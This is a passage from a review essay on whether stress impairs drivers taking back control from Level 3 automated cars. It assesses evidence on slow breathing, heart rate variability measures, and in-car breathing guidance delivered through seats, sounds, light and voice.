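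Stress before the warning may still be harmful, even though Agrawal and Peeta found no effect from it. They used the ordinary variation between drivers and runs as their measure of stress, and few of the drivers may have been seriously upset. Looking at the road before the warning didn't predict the score either, although it ought to help a driver understand the situation. If the analysis missed that benefit, it might also have missed harm from stress.

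*Effects of User Interface Assertiveness on Acute Stress and Performance*, published by Vanessa Kraut in 2022, describes a planned experiment that would vary the sound of the takeover request. Kraut expected forceful signals to make drivers brake and steer sooner, but also to stress them and make their steering worse. She noted that drivers can take up to 40 seconds to regain full control, so a signal that helps in the first second might do harm later.

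*Assertive Takeover Requests* (Kraut, Motnikar and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers reacted faster and braked harder after an assertive signal. It found no other differences in driving, and no difference in stress, either immediately or later. This is good news for designers who want a forceful alarm, but if the signal did not make drivers more stressed, the experiment could not show how more stress would have affected their driving.

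Hu and Hu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of auditory takeover request signals frequency on drivers*, did find a difference in stress. Their 16 drivers heard requests in which the beeps were 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second apart, and then had to change lanes. The effect of the beeps on the drivers' bodies followed Stevens' power law, a rule from the study of perception that relates the strength of a response *S* to the strength of a stimulus *f*:

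$$S = k f^{n}$$

Here *f* is the rate of the beeps, and *k* and *n* are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If *n* were 0.5, drivers would show twice as much stress when the beeps came four times as fast. Three beep rates are a weak basis for choosing this formula over others, since many curves pass close to three points.

The beep rate had no significant effect on takeover performance, and stress was not correlated with takeover time. It is less clear whether stress affected steering. The paper's highlights report a correlation between stress and steering wheel speed, but according to the abstract there was no significant one. The measure of stress is also doubtful because it came from the 10 seconds after each request. That is too short for RMSSD. It is also too short for the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rate, because a single slow fluctuation can last up to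 25 seconds.

An emergency would probably be more stressful than any alarm sound. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023), in *Exploration of driver stress when resuming control from highly automated driving*, studied drivers who had to take back control in an emergency. An emergency makes it hard to test whether an earlier phone call does harm, because it can frighten every driver and so hide the difference between those who were calm beforehand and those who were not. Such a test would have to use the same emergency after both a stressful and a neutral task.

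The remedies differ too. A gentler alarm could reduce the stress of the request itself. The skin conductance peaks in the tablet experiment by Du and colleagues suggest that a longer time budget could as well. Breathing exercises before the request could help with this kind of stress only if a calmer driver also reacts more calmly to the alarm, which none of these experiments tested.

### Reasons to think that stress matters little

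Emotion felt before a takeover request has not changed takeover time much, which could be used to question the second premise. In the film experiment by Du and colleagues, the four average takeover times were within 0.2 seconds of each other, and Sanghavi and colleagues did not find that anger influenced response time. A plausible reason is that the request directs every driver's attention and may alarm calm drivers enough to remove most of the difference between them and stressed ones.

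Arousal may even help drivers. Du and colleagues cite experiments on manual driving in which people responded faster to hazards after seeing arousing pictures, and responded better to the speed of the car ahead while listening to arousing music. In their own experiment, high arousal did not speed up takeovers, but peak acceleration tended to be lower (p = 0.08). Aroused drivers in ViE-Take also steered and braked more gently.

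A sceptic can also question the studies that did find harm. Researchers can test takeover time, acceleration, jerk, lane position and time to collision, and with that many measures, at least one will often be significant by chance. The measure that shows harm changes from study to study, so the results might all be false positives.

These objections are reasonable, but they mostly concern takeover time, where stress is least likely to show because the first movements are largely reflexive. Liu found that stressed drivers kept their lane less well on both types of road, and anger affected takeover quality in an experiment where it was not a notable influence on response time. Takeover time alone is therefore a poor basis for doubting that stress affects takeovers.

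Arousal that helps drivers take over is also not necessarily stress. In the film experiment, the students with the lowest acceleration and jerk were aroused and in a good mood. Those who were aroused and upset took over about 0.2 seconds sooner, but with 55% higher peak acceleration and almost three times as much jerk. The arousing effect of lively music is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of a hostile call.

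A study by Dingus and colleagues (2016), cited by Du and colleagues, recorded people during everyday driving and found that those who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had 9.8 times the usual risk of a crash. They were driving manually, so the figure can't be transferred to takeovers. The researchers also did not assign the emotions, so part of the association may come from the circumstances that upset these drivers or from the kind of people who get upset at the wheel. Still, the finding suggests that the weak emotions produced by film clips may be a poor model of how strong emotions affect drivers.

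The second premise is plausible for takeover quality but has little support for takeover time. Liu's thesis is the best evidence that high stress makes drivers less steady, and the work on anger suggests that emotion can matter even when the secondary task stays the same. Neither shows how much of the harm comes from stress alone. Finding out would take an experiment with all four combinations of load and threat.

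It is also unclear whether stress impairs driving because it raises arousal or because it is unpleasant. Slowing a driver's breathing could directly address high arousal. But if the unpleasantness is the cause, as the film experiment suggests, lowering arousal might not improve the driver's mood or driving, and a joke or some good news could help more.

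## How slow breathing lowers stress, and how well it works outside the car

A driver can't lower her heart rate at will, but she can breathe more slowly, and her heart responds within a single breath. It is harder to tell whether she also becomes calmer, because slow breathing would change the rhythm of her heartbeat even if she stayed upset.

### From the breath to the heartbeat

The vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart and slows it. *The Relevance of Heart Rate Variability for Hypnotherapy and Psychotherapy* explains that this slowing effect weakens when a person breathes in, so the heart speeds up, and returns when the person breathes out. In *Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia is Mainly Driven by Central Feedforward Mechanisms*, Skytioti and Elstad (2022) compared 19 healthy young people breathing on their own and with a ventilator, which still stretched their lungs but reduced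 the brain's work in breathing. They concluded that this heart rhythm comes mainly from the brain's own breathing signals and not from the stretching of the lungs.

The baroreflex is a reflex that steadies blood pressure. When pressure rises, sensors in the aorta and neck arteries fire faster, and the brainstem responds by slowing the heart and widening the blood vessels. When pressure falls, the opposite happens. According to *Slow Breathing and Hypoxic Challenge*, stress suppresses this reflex, so heart rate and blood pressure can rise together.

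Blood pressure follows a change in heart rate after about five seconds, which is why breathing six times a minute has a special effect. At that pace, each breath takes 10 seconds, for example 4 seconds in and 6 seconds out. Breathing in raises heart rate at once and blood pressure about five seconds later. By then the person is breathing out, which slows the heart, and the reflex slows it further to bring the pressure down. Pressure falls about five seconds later, just as the next breath in begins, so the reflex and the breath speed up the heart together.

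At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes four seconds. By the time blood pressure rises, after five seconds, the person is already breathing in again, so the reflex slows the heart while inhaling speeds it up.

In *A Practical Guide to Resonance Frequency Assessment for Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback*, Shaffer and Meehan (2020) call this amplification "resonance" and report that it makes the swings in heart rate 4 to 10 times as large as at rest. The best breathing pace varies from 4.5 to 6.5 breaths a minute among adults and from 6.5 to 9.5 among children, who have less blood.

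### Does slow breathing make the vagus nerve more active?

Many accounts of slow breathing assume that larger swings in heart rate mean a more active vagus nerve and therefore a calmer person. *Breathwork for Chronic Stress and Mental Health* offers a possible mechanism: breathing out for about five seconds gives the nerve's chemical messenger time to take full effect on the heart.

Other researchers argue that slow breathing makes vagal activity vary more within each breath without raising its average. Shaffer and Ginsberg describe a test of this that Grossman proposed. If people slow their breathing from 15 to 6 breaths a minute, their heart rate should swing more widely, but its average should hardly change. Higher average vagal activity would lower the average heart rate. *Different effects of inspiratory duration and expiratory duration* likewise notes that average vagal activity may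 stay about the same when people change how long they breathe in and out.

Slow breathing could still be calming even if the sceptics are right. *Slow Breathing and Hypoxic Challenge* cites evidence that it reduces the nerve signals that constrict blood vessels. The effect may also be partly psychological. *Simply breathing anxiety away?* (Riedl, Bracklo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that controlling one's breath can restore a sense of control, and that concentrating on it draws attention away from worries. A driver who is replaying an argument might benefit from that distraction, but only while she is free to concentrate on her breathing.

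### The heart rate variability trap

Because slow breathing enlarges the swings, it can raise heart rate variability without making anyone calmer. A simplified calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose the intervals between heartbeats rise and fall in a smooth wave, by *A* milliseconds to either side of their average, with *N* heartbeats per breath. The two common indices are then

$$\text{SDNN}=\frac{A}{\sqrt{2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{2}\,A\,\sin\frac{\pi}{N}$$

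The table applies these formulas to a person whose heart rate averages 60 beats a minute, assuming that slow breathing makes the swings four times as large, the low end of Shaffer and Meehan's range.

| Breaths per minute | Heartbeats per breath | Swing around the average interval | Average heart rate | SDNN | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | ±30 ms | 60 | 21 ms | 30 ms |
| 6 | 10 | ±120 ms | 60 | 85 ms | 52 ms |

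SDNN quadruples and RMSSD rises by about 75%, although the average heart rate is the same. Some researchers recommend RMSSD because breathing affects it less. In *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024) reject this solution because RMSSD may no longer isolate vagus nerve activity in people who breathe slowly.

Slow breathing can also make a calm person look stressed. Researchers usually count heart-rate fluctuations as fast if they repeat between 0.12 and 0.40 times a second, which corresponds to 7.2 to 24 breaths a minute. At six breaths a minute, the fluctuations caused by breathing fall below this range and count as slow. This raises the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations, a rise that Liu and colleagues interpreted as stress in drivers who were summarising news.

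Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring heart rate variability once people are breathing normally again, or by using average heart rate, stress markers in saliva, anxiety ratings or performance on a later task instead. Anxiety ratings have a different weakness, because people who have just done a relaxation exercise may expect to feel relaxed.

### Slow paced breathing, box breathing and prolonged exhalation

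Researchers have tested several breathing patterns, which differ in pace and in how much attention they require.

| Pattern | Timing | Guided breaths per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Slow paced breathing | 4 s in, 6 s out | 6 |
| Box breathing | 4 s in, 4 s hold, 4 s out, 4 s hold | 3.75 |
| Prolonged exhalation, as occasional deep breaths | 3 s in, 6 s out, once every 30 s | 2, with normal breathing in between |
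| Cyclic sighing | 3 s in, 1 s further in, 8 s out | 5 |

Prolonged exhalation can also mean making every breath out longer than the breath in, so two studies of it may have tested quite different exercises. Soldiers and police officers use box breathing, which they call tactical or combat breathing.

### Breathing before a stressful speech

*Box breathing and prolonged exhalation reduces markers of physiological stress reactivity* (McAllister, Martaindale and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these patterns in a virtual version of the Trier Social Stress Test. The researchers randomly assigned 66 young adults to box breathing, occasional prolonged exhalations or normal breathing, with 22 in each group. Participants gave a speech to convince two judges on a video call, who were actually a recording, that they were right for a job. They then did a colour-word task and mental arithmetic. They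 did their breathing exercise for five minutes before the speech and one minute after it, following an on-screen timer.

The table shows the average changes from before to after the stress test. Alpha-amylase is an enzyme in saliva that rises with arousal.

| Measure | Normal breathing | Box breathing | Prolonged exhalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | +4.4 | −6.4 | −5.3 |
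| Alpha-amylase (units per millilitre) | +27.7 | +1.9 | −1.2 |
| Anxiety (points on a six-item questionnaire) | +1.6 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

The exercises look less effective if we compare the groups' levels after the test instead of these changes. After the test, heart rate was 7.8 beats per minute lower with box breathing than with normal breathing (p = 0.047). With prolonged exhalation it was 4.5 beats per minute lower, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Anxiety was about the same in all three groups. The normal-breathing group had been less anxious than the others before the exercises, so part of its increase in anxiety may have been a return to a more typical level.

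The box-breathing group also started with alpha-amylase about 34 units lower than the normal-breathing group. After the test, the difference was 60 units. The increase of about 26 units still supports an effect, as does *Slow Breathing Reduces Biomarkers of Stress*, which used a virtual-reality active-shooter drill.

Heart rate variability didn't differ between the groups. McAllister and colleagues measured it at rest and not during the exercises, which avoids capturing the direct effect of slow breathing on heart rate but could miss a short-lived benefit. Cortisol didn't rise in any group, so the experiment couldn't show whether breathing lowers it. The exercises made no difference to performance on the colour-word task or the arithmetic, although participants did both right after a minute of guided breathing.

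Resonance is unlikely to explain the calming effect. Box breathing is slower than the range in which resonance occurs, and the prolonged-exhalation group took only 12 guided breaths and breathed normally the rest of the time.

Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023), in *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, give another reason to doubt that the exact pace matters. They randomly assigned 400 people to follow recordings for about ten minutes a day over four weeks, at either 5.5 breaths a minute or 12, which is within the normal range at rest. Stress scores fell from 15.7 to 12.7 at the slow pace and from 15.6 to 12.6 at the faster one. Sitting quietly, following a rhythm and expecting to feel better may have produced the whole improvement, or stress may have fallen over time in both groups anyway. But the questionnaire covered the past week, so the result doesn't rule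 out a benefit of slow breathing in the minutes after an upsetting call.

### Breathing before a simulated emergency

A driver needs to perform well as well as feel calm. In *Effects of relaxing breathing paired with cardiac biofeedback on performance and relaxation*, Schlatter, Thérond and colleagues (2022) tested whether slow breathing helps with both. Each of 34 trainee doctors in Lyon had to manage a simulated emergency, such as a complication during childbirth. After the briefing, they spent five minutes on one of three activities. One group breathed in for 4 seconds and out for 6, following a moving cursor. Another did the same while watching their heart rate variability on a phone and trying to raise it. The control group read normal laboratory results unrelated to the emergency.

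Two assessors who didn't know which group each trainee belonged to scored performance from video, on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group averaged 64, the breathing group 71 and the biofeedback group 72. Schlatter and colleagues describe the gain from breathing alone as 7%, but it is 7 points on the scale (98.3% confidence interval 0.3 to 13.7), or about 11% of the control group's score. Adding biofeedback changed the score by only 0.8 points, which is no reason to prefer it, although a modest benefit is still possible with groups of only 11 or 12. Both breathing groups also rated their stress about 2 points lower on a 10-point scale after the exercise.

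The gain came mainly from clinical skills, where the breathing group scored 58 and the control group 48. Scores for non-technical skills didn't differ significantly.

The trial doesn't prove that lower stress caused the better performance. The breathing groups could think about the emergency during their five minutes, while the control group had to read unrelated results, which may have distracted them from the briefing. Schlatter and colleagues also assigned activities by training session, with up to four trainees in each, but analysed the trainees as if they were independent. The confidence interval almost reaches zero, so even a small error from this could matter.

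### How much time and practice it takes

*Breathing Practices for Stress and Anxiety Reduction* (Bentley, D'Andrea-Penna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 58 clinical studies with 72 breathing interventions, of which 54 significantly reduced stress or anxiety on questionnaires. In studies that deliberately made people stressed, for example with a speech or the threat of an electric shock, only 5 of 11 interventions worked. These studies resemble the driver's situation more closely than a course for anxious patients does.

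Six of the nine interventions with sessions under five minutes failed, but sessions longer than ten minutes were no more effective than those of five to ten minutes. Repeated sessions and human instruction were also associated with success. Of the 23 interventions that consisted of a single session, 10 worked, and nine of those 10 included instruction from a person, live or recorded. Of the eight simple exercises done in a single session with only a device for guidance, seven failed. The exception was in the trial by Schlatter and colleagues, where an investigator stayed in the room and the participants were doctors.

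So a car that offered a breathing exercise to a driver who had never tried one would be using one of the least successful formats. The counts are only a rough guide, because small studies can miss a real effect and Bentley and colleagues rated only 7 of the 58 studies as good quality. Studies that gave participants more practice may also have differed in other ways.

Riedl and colleagues tested a much shorter exercise in everyday life. The 47 students in their study opened an app whenever they felt anxious or tense. The app randomly assigned them about 70 seconds of box breathing, about 70 seconds of cyclic sighing, or no exercise, and each student completed each condition six times. Anxiety had fallen more with either exercise than with none five minutes after the students first reported it. This suggests that a minute can be enough, but the students had practised the exercises six times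 beforehand, and the study compared them only with doing nothing.

The students also took an attention test at that point and reacted more slowly after either exercise than after no exercise. After box breathing, they made fewer inhibition errors, especially if they were generally anxious. If the same happened in a car, a driver might start to steer later but be less likely to swerve on impulse.

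### Breathing slowly while doing something else

Quigley and colleagues warn that following a breathing rhythm takes considerable effort and can divide attention, especially when people are also doing something mentally demanding. *The International Performance, Resilience and Efficiency Program Protocol*, a paper on a training programme for police, makes the same objection to counting breaths on duty. It describes an experiment in which 30 officer cadets and civilian students did a colour-word task. Box breathing lowered their heart rate more than prolonged exhalation did, but they were slower and less accurate at the task. The exercise that calms the body most may therefore not be the best one for a person who has to act.

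People might avoid this drawback by learning to breathe slowly until they no longer need a guide. Gummidela, da Cunha Silva and Gutierrez-Osuna (2021), in *Evaluating the Role of Breathing Guidance on Game-Based Interventions for Relaxation Training*, tried to teach this with a puzzle game that became harder when players breathed faster than six times a minute. Other groups played the game with a pacing sound in the background, or had no game and used either the sound or a display of their breathing rate. A control group played the game without any guidance.

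In the laboratory, 30 people did a colour-word task before and after half an hour of training. Breathing during the task slowed significantly only in the group whose game responded to their breathing. This is weak evidence that responsive games teach the skill better, because each group had only six people and the changes didn't differ significantly between groups.

In a second experiment, 36 people practised over a day. Their breathing during the colour-word task slowed from 18.7 to 15.3 breaths a minute, and it was 14.3 during an arithmetic game that was new to them. The training may have carried over to the unfamiliar task, but everyone had practised with some form of guidance, so they may instead have become used to being tested. Even after training, they breathed more than twice as fast as the target. Gummidela and colleagues had no independent measure of relaxation, so slower breathing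 doesn't show that people were calmer.

Only three of the six laboratory participants who heard the pacing sound while playing the game said they could concentrate on the game, compared with all six whose game responded to their breathing. One participant who heard the sound described switching between playing and breathing. A driver who follows a breathing rhythm while writing an email might do the same.

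### What this means for a driver

The best evidence for the third premise comes from people who stopped what they were doing and gave the breathing exercise their full attention. A driver in a Level 3 car could do that between tasks, but the evidence is much weaker for doing the exercise while working.

The order of events also matters. McAllister et al. and Schlatter et al. had people breathe slowly before a stressful event they were expecting. A driver who has just had a hostile call needs to recover from stress that has already begun, and she doesn't know when the next takeover request will come. Riedl et al. studied recovery from real anxiety but followed it for only a few minutes, so their study can't show whether the benefit would last until a takeover request twenty minutes later.

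Even a 70-second exercise is far longer than a typical time budget, so the car would have to offer it when the call ended, without knowing whether a takeover would follow. The driver could first learn it at home from a person or a recording, so that she wouldn't have to work out the instructions in a moving car while still upset.

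## Guiding a driver's breathing without distracting them

The fourth premise in the case for calming drivers is that a car can guide their breathing without taking much of their attention. Engineers have tried vibrating seats, spoken instructions, chords, pulsing noise, light and wind. They mostly tested these on people who were driving manually, which is a harder test than a Level 3 drive but does not include the takeover.

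### Effortless guidance and harmless guidance

When designers call breathing guidance "unobtrusive", they may mean that it works without deliberate effort or that it doesn't impair driving. Deliberately following a breathing rhythm at a red light takes effort but probably does no harm. A soft, pulsing sound might slow a driver's breathing without effort but also make her sleepy.

In *Towards Mindless Stress Regulation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Béquet, Hidalgo-Muñoz and Jallais (2020) call techniques "mindless" if they regulate stress without interfering with an ongoing task. Their systematic review takes its criteria from Adams and colleagues (2015). A mindless technique relies on fast, automatic processes, works whatever the user's motivation, and lets the user continue another activity undisturbed. Requiring little effort is separate from leaving the other activity undisturbed,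 and a technique can do only one of these. The review also includes two studies of a vibrating seat that slows people's breathing only if they choose to follow it.

To test whether guidance is effortless, researchers should keep its purpose from drivers, compare their breathing with and without it, and ask afterwards whether they noticed it. They also have to measure driving, including in difficult moments, and show that any harm from the guidance is smaller than a limit set in advance. The guidance must also slow breathing, because guidance with no effect at all would pass the test for harm.

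### Following a seat or a voice

*Just Breathe* (Paredes, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared a vibrating seat with a computer voice as ways to guide breathing in a driving simulator. Half of the 24 participants drove manually, and half sat in a fully automated car. The seat had 41 small motors in its backrest. A vibration moving up the back meant "breathe in", and one moving down meant "breathe out". The voice spoke the same instructions. Both set a pace 30% below the participant's resting breathing rate. Each drive had two minutes without guidance, two with it and two more without.

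During the guidance, breathing slowed from 16.5 to 11.8 breaths a minute on average, and in the two minutes afterwards it was still slower than at the start. The voice had the stronger immediate effect, but 19 of the 24 participants preferred the seat. They rated the seat 3.7 for distraction on a scale from 0 to 10, and the voice 5.3.

It is less clear that anyone became calmer. Skin conductance and reported stress didn't change significantly. RMSSD, the measure of beat-to-beat changes in heart rhythm, rose during the guidance, but slow breathing can raise it even when a person is no calmer. The researchers hadn't stressed the participants beforehand, so there may have been little stress to reduce.

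In *Calm Commute*, Balters, Mauriello and colleagues (2020) put a similar seat in a real car and did stress the drivers. Their 24 commuters drove laps of about 560 metres in an empty underground garage. Each made two eight-minute drives. Before one drive, they counted backwards in steps of 13, starting again after each mistake, and heavy metal played for the first two minutes of that drive. Before the other, they only waited. Half the commuters received three minutes of breathing guidance in each drive, and the other half received none.

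Guided drivers slowed their breathing from 16.5 to 12.3 breaths a minute (25%) after the stressful task, and from 14.2 to 12.1 (15%) after waiting. These averages exclude two guided drivers whose breathing slowed by less than 10%, because the researchers judged that they hadn't engaged with the seat. Excluding people for whom a technique failed makes it look more effective. Even so, Balters and colleagues did not count the difference from the control group as significant in either drive.

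Heart rate didn't change, although eight of the guided drivers said after each condition that the seat had reduced their stress. One driver said the guidance was distracting in the calm drive because it was tiring. Two others worried it could make an already tired driver sleepy. That risk matters in a Level 3 car, where a driver may be drowsy before the guidance starts.

In both seat experiments, drivers ended up at about 12 breaths a minute. That is twice the usual pace for resonance breathing and the same pace as the comparison group in the trial by Fincham and colleagues. The experiments therefore show that many people can follow a breathing guide in a car, but not that they get the particular benefits of very slow breathing.

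### Does no measurable harm mean no harm?

Paredes and colleagues concluded that their guidance didn't affect driving safety. Their 12 manual drivers each did four drives, 48 in all. The paper's averages imply totals of 10 hard brakes in the two minutes before the guidance, 15 during it and 21 in the two minutes after. These differences weren't significant, but with so few events, an ordinary significance test could easily miss a real increase.

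An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two conditions differ by more than an acceptable amount. Researchers first set that amount, called the margin. In the usual version, they may conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

Paredes and colleagues ran such tests with a margin of 10%. The interval for hard braking ran from 0.075 fewer to 0.283 more brakes per two-minute period. If the margin means 0.1 hard brakes, the interval extends well beyond it, so the test fails to show that the guidance was harmless. It doesn't show harm either, because the interval includes zero. The researchers nevertheless interpreted the failed test as evidence of an increase, which they then dismissed as too small to matter in practice.

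Mild lane violations, in which at least one wheel touched or crossed a lane marking, became more frequent during the guidance. The 90% interval for this increase was 0.025 to 0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1. The violations became even more frequent after the guidance stopped, so tiredness may also have been a cause. The experiment had no drives without guidance that could separate the two effects. Béquet and colleagues summarise these results as no difference in driving performance, which is more reassuring than the data justify.

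How many drivers would a convincing test need? Suppose each person drives with and without guidance, and the guidance truly makes no difference. For an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test, the number of drivers *n* is roughly

$$n\approx 8.6\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where Δ is the margin and *s* is the standard deviation of the individual differences between the two drives. For example, researchers might accept a change in takeover time of up to 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres. If *s* were 0.6 seconds, they would need about 77 drivers. With 24 drivers, they could expect to pass only with a margin of about 0.36 seconds, or 12 metres. If they wanted to rule out only a delay, and didn't mind if guidance made drivers faster, about 56 drivers would be enough.

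By the same formula, given how much the hard-braking counts varied, Paredes and colleagues would have needed about 480 drives for a margin of 0.1 hard brakes, ten times as many as they had. Drives by the same person tend to resemble each other, so 480 drives by 12 people would provide less information than 480 drives by different people.

A short test without dangerous events is weak evidence that guidance is safe. Balters and colleagues recorded no hard brakes or severe lane departures, but their 12 guided drivers received at most 72 minutes of guidance in total. A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *T* minutes, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*T* per minute at the 95% confidence level. The result is therefore compatible with a hard brake every 24 minutes. The drivers also had little reason to brake hard in an empty garage. Because some cameras failed, the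 researchers had full lane records for only six guided drivers, who made slightly more mild lane departures during the guidance.

### Guides that drivers barely notice

If following a guide takes attention, a subtler sound that drivers don't have to follow might avoid that demand. *Studying Personalized Just-in-time Auditory Breathing Guides and Potential Safety Implications* (Zepf, El Haouij and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulator, using data from 24 people who drove manually through a city for five minutes in each of three conditions. In the first, they heard constant white noise. In the second, they also heard one chord for breathing in and another for breathing out, which they had practised following. In the third, the volume of the noise rose and fell without explanation. Both guides came on only when a driver was breathing about 20% faster than at rest.

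| Sound | Time spent at or below the target breathing rate | Effect on driving, compared with constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 15% | – |
| Chords to follow | 63% | More crashes and more speeding |
| Pulsing noise | 12% | No detectable change |

The chords slowed breathing but seem to have distracted drivers. The pulsing noise had no detectable effect on breathing and did no detectable harm. The chords didn't lower skin conductance or reported stress either. The nine drivers with five years' experience or less found the chords more stressful than the pulsing noise and committed more infractions while hearing them. Several participants said the chords were manageable on simple roads but hard to follow in complex traffic.

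The evidence on crashes is borderline (p = 0.05 across the three conditions). Ten drivers never crashed, so the result depends on the others, one of whom crashed five times in a single drive. Total infractions didn't differ significantly. Still, this small experiment found possible harm, and the seat experiments had reported none. The reason may be that its city traffic left drivers with little attention to spare.

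Six drivers said they had noticed, or might have noticed, some feedback in the pulsing noise. But six also said this about the constant noise, which contained no feedback, so drivers may have been guessing in both cases. The noise went unnoticed, as required, possibly because it was too faint to influence anyone.

*AmbientBreath* (Lee, Elhaouij and Picard, 2021) tried to strengthen the effect by adding signals for other senses. The system could combine pulsing noise with a strip of light that brightened and dimmed, or with fans that blew air at the driver, in the same rhythm. In the first study, 23 people drove manually without knowing what the signals were for, and none of the combinations slowed their breathing. Drivers committed more infractions with the pulsing noise alone than with constant noise, although Zepf and colleagues had found no such harm from a very similar sound. Unless this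 result is due to chance, a breathing guide can impair driving even if drivers don't follow it.

In the second study, 31 people chose their preferred signal. Sixteen chose sound with wind, twelve chose sound alone, and three chose sound with light, which almost everyone else considered the most distracting. In manual driving, the chosen signal had no clear effect on breathing until the researchers explained it and had participants follow it for three breaths. After this short training, participants breathed markedly more slowly, none crashed, and they didn't report a higher workload. But the drive with training always came last, when participants knew the route and the simulator best. Three participants found the guidance so distracting that they ignored it.

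In the drives most relevant to a Level 3 car, the simulator seemed to drive itself while a person out of sight controlled it, and the signals slowed breathing even without training. Lee and colleagues describe this as subconscious engagement, but before choosing a signal, participants had heard a recording that described all the options as "designed to calm your breathing while driving". Some may have followed the rhythm on purpose, which is easy for someone with nothing else to do.

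Both teams cite an office study by Ghandeharioun and Picard (2017), in which barely perceptible rhythms slowed people's breathing while they read at a computer. A Level 3 driver reading on a tablet is more like these office workers than like someone steering through city traffic, so effortless guidance might still work for her even though it failed in manual driving. However, the office workers heard or saw the rhythms for 40 to 50 minutes, while the drivers had five minutes. Effortless guidance may be too slow to help someone who has just had an upsetting call.

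### Music, a calmer voice and a butterfly on the wrist

A car could also try to calm drivers without giving them a breathing rhythm to follow. A review by Béquet and colleagues, covering work up to mid-2020, includes 26 experiments, six of them in a driving context. In one of the six, by Bhandari and colleagues, 28 people played a racing game while a system added white noise to their music depending on how they were breathing. Their breathing slowed and their skin conductance fell. The participants knew what the noise meant, so the technique still relied on their cooperation, but they could also enjoy the music.

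*EmpathicGPS*, an experiment with 18 people, varied the tone of a navigation voice. In one condition, the voice became calmer when skin conductance indicated that the driver was aroused. This worked no better than a voice that was calm all the time, although participants found it pleasant. A voice that didn't suit the driver's state was associated with more stress and harder braking. A carmaker might therefore get most of the benefit from a calm voice without detecting stress, and would avoid the risk of misreading the driver.

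Biofeedback can also be deliberately false. In experiments by Costa and colleagues and by Azevedo and colleagues, people wearing a wristband that vibrated like a slow heartbeat became less anxious than others in a stressful situation. Béquet and colleagues report that a later attempt to replicate Azevedo and colleagues' result failed. In another experiment by Costa and colleagues, people with slow heartbeat vibrations did better at mental arithmetic but reacted more slowly. An office worker might benefit from that trade-off, but a driver has only seconds to take over.

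MoodWings (MacLean et al., 2013) was a butterfly-shaped device, worn on the wrist, that gave drivers true information about their arousal. It moved its wings according to their skin conductance. The 11 people who tested it felt more stressed when the butterfly moved but drove more safely.

MacLean and colleagues attributed the extra stress to a lack of training. The display may also have alerted people to tension they would have overlooked, and so made them drive more carefully. Or the extra arousal may have kept them attentive, as the inverted-U account would predict for drivers whose arousal was below the optimal level. With 11 participants, the results may also be due to chance.

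Felt stress and driving safety are different outcomes, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Drivers using MoodWings felt more stressed but drove more safely, so a carmaker that judged it only by how they felt would reject it. Slow breathing and driving safety can also diverge. In the experiment by Zepf and colleagues, drivers were better at breathing slowly with the chords, but their driving got worse.

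### Touch, sound, light and voice

Multiple resource theory suggests which secondary tasks each kind of guidance would disturb most. In a Level 3 car, the takeover request must also remain easy to notice during the guidance. The two middle columns of the table apply this reasoning to a driver with a secondary task. They are predictions, because none of the four breathing experiments included a takeover request.

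| Guidance | Secondary tasks it should disturb most | Takeover signal it could mask | Experience in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration in the seat | Few, since most tasks don't involve feeling with the back | A vibrating seat | Slowed breathing; less distracting than a voice |
| Chords or pulsing noise | Calls, music and films | A warning tone | Chords slowed breathing but went with more crashes; pulsing noise had mixed results |
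| Voice | Calls, reading and writing, because all of them use words | A spoken request | Slowed breathing; more distracting than the seat |
| Light | Reading and watching videos | A warning light | Most drivers found it distracting |

Touch looks like the best choice for a driver who has been reading or talking on the phone, but it is also useful for warnings for the same reason. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2007) in which drivers braked sooner after a warning that combined sound and vibration than after either alone. A vibration that signals a takeover request may stand out less if the seat has been vibrating for several minutes. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the warning a different pattern or sending it to another part of the body. They also have to avoid rhythms that drivers associate with something else. Lee and colleagues decided against heartbeat-like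 vibrations partly because a car's indicators flash at a similar rate, 60 to 120 times a minute.

Light might be more acceptable when the car drives itself, as two participants in *AmbientBreath* said they would have preferred it then. But it would compete with the tablet instead of the road for the driver's attention, and a driver absorbed in a document might not see it.

Controlling one's breath takes effort, whichever sense the guidance uses. One participant in the experiment by Zepf and colleagues compared following the wordless chords to having a phone call. Even a seat that guides breathing silently is therefore best used in a pause between tasks.

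### When the takeover request comes

The guidance should stop as soon as the car asks the driver to take over, but existing designs don't do this. The system that Zepf and colleagues built always finished the current breath before stopping. Its target rates ranged from 5 to 15 breaths a minute, so a full breath took 4 to 12 seconds and the guidance could outlast a time budget of 7 seconds. A Level 3 car would have to cut it off in the middle of a breath, ideally with a signal distinct enough that the driver doesn't wait for the rhythm to continue.

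The driver may also keep breathing slowly on her own, as participants did in both seat experiments. This doesn't distract her if it has become automatic, but if she is still counting, it competes with looking at the road. Some participants told Paredes and colleagues that they ignored the guidance when traffic became difficult. That is encouraging, but they were already watching the road and could see the difficulty coming, whereas a driver who has closed her eyes to concentrate on her breathing would first have to open them.

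The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a driver who isn't steering, has paused her secondary task and already knows how to follow the guide. The evidence for guidance that works without effort is much weaker, and a clearly audible guide may be dangerous in demanding manual driving. To test the premise during takeovers, researchers would have to issue requests at unpredictable points in the breathing cycle and compare guided drivers with others who had been resting without guidance. They would also need enough drivers to rule out a delay that could cause a crash.

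## Whether stress regulation restores the takeover

The fifth premise, that lowering stress restores takeover performance, has less direct evidence than the other four. A car might guide a driver's breathing without distracting her and still not make her takeover any safer. Most of the relevant experiments show only whether people breathe more slowly or feel better.

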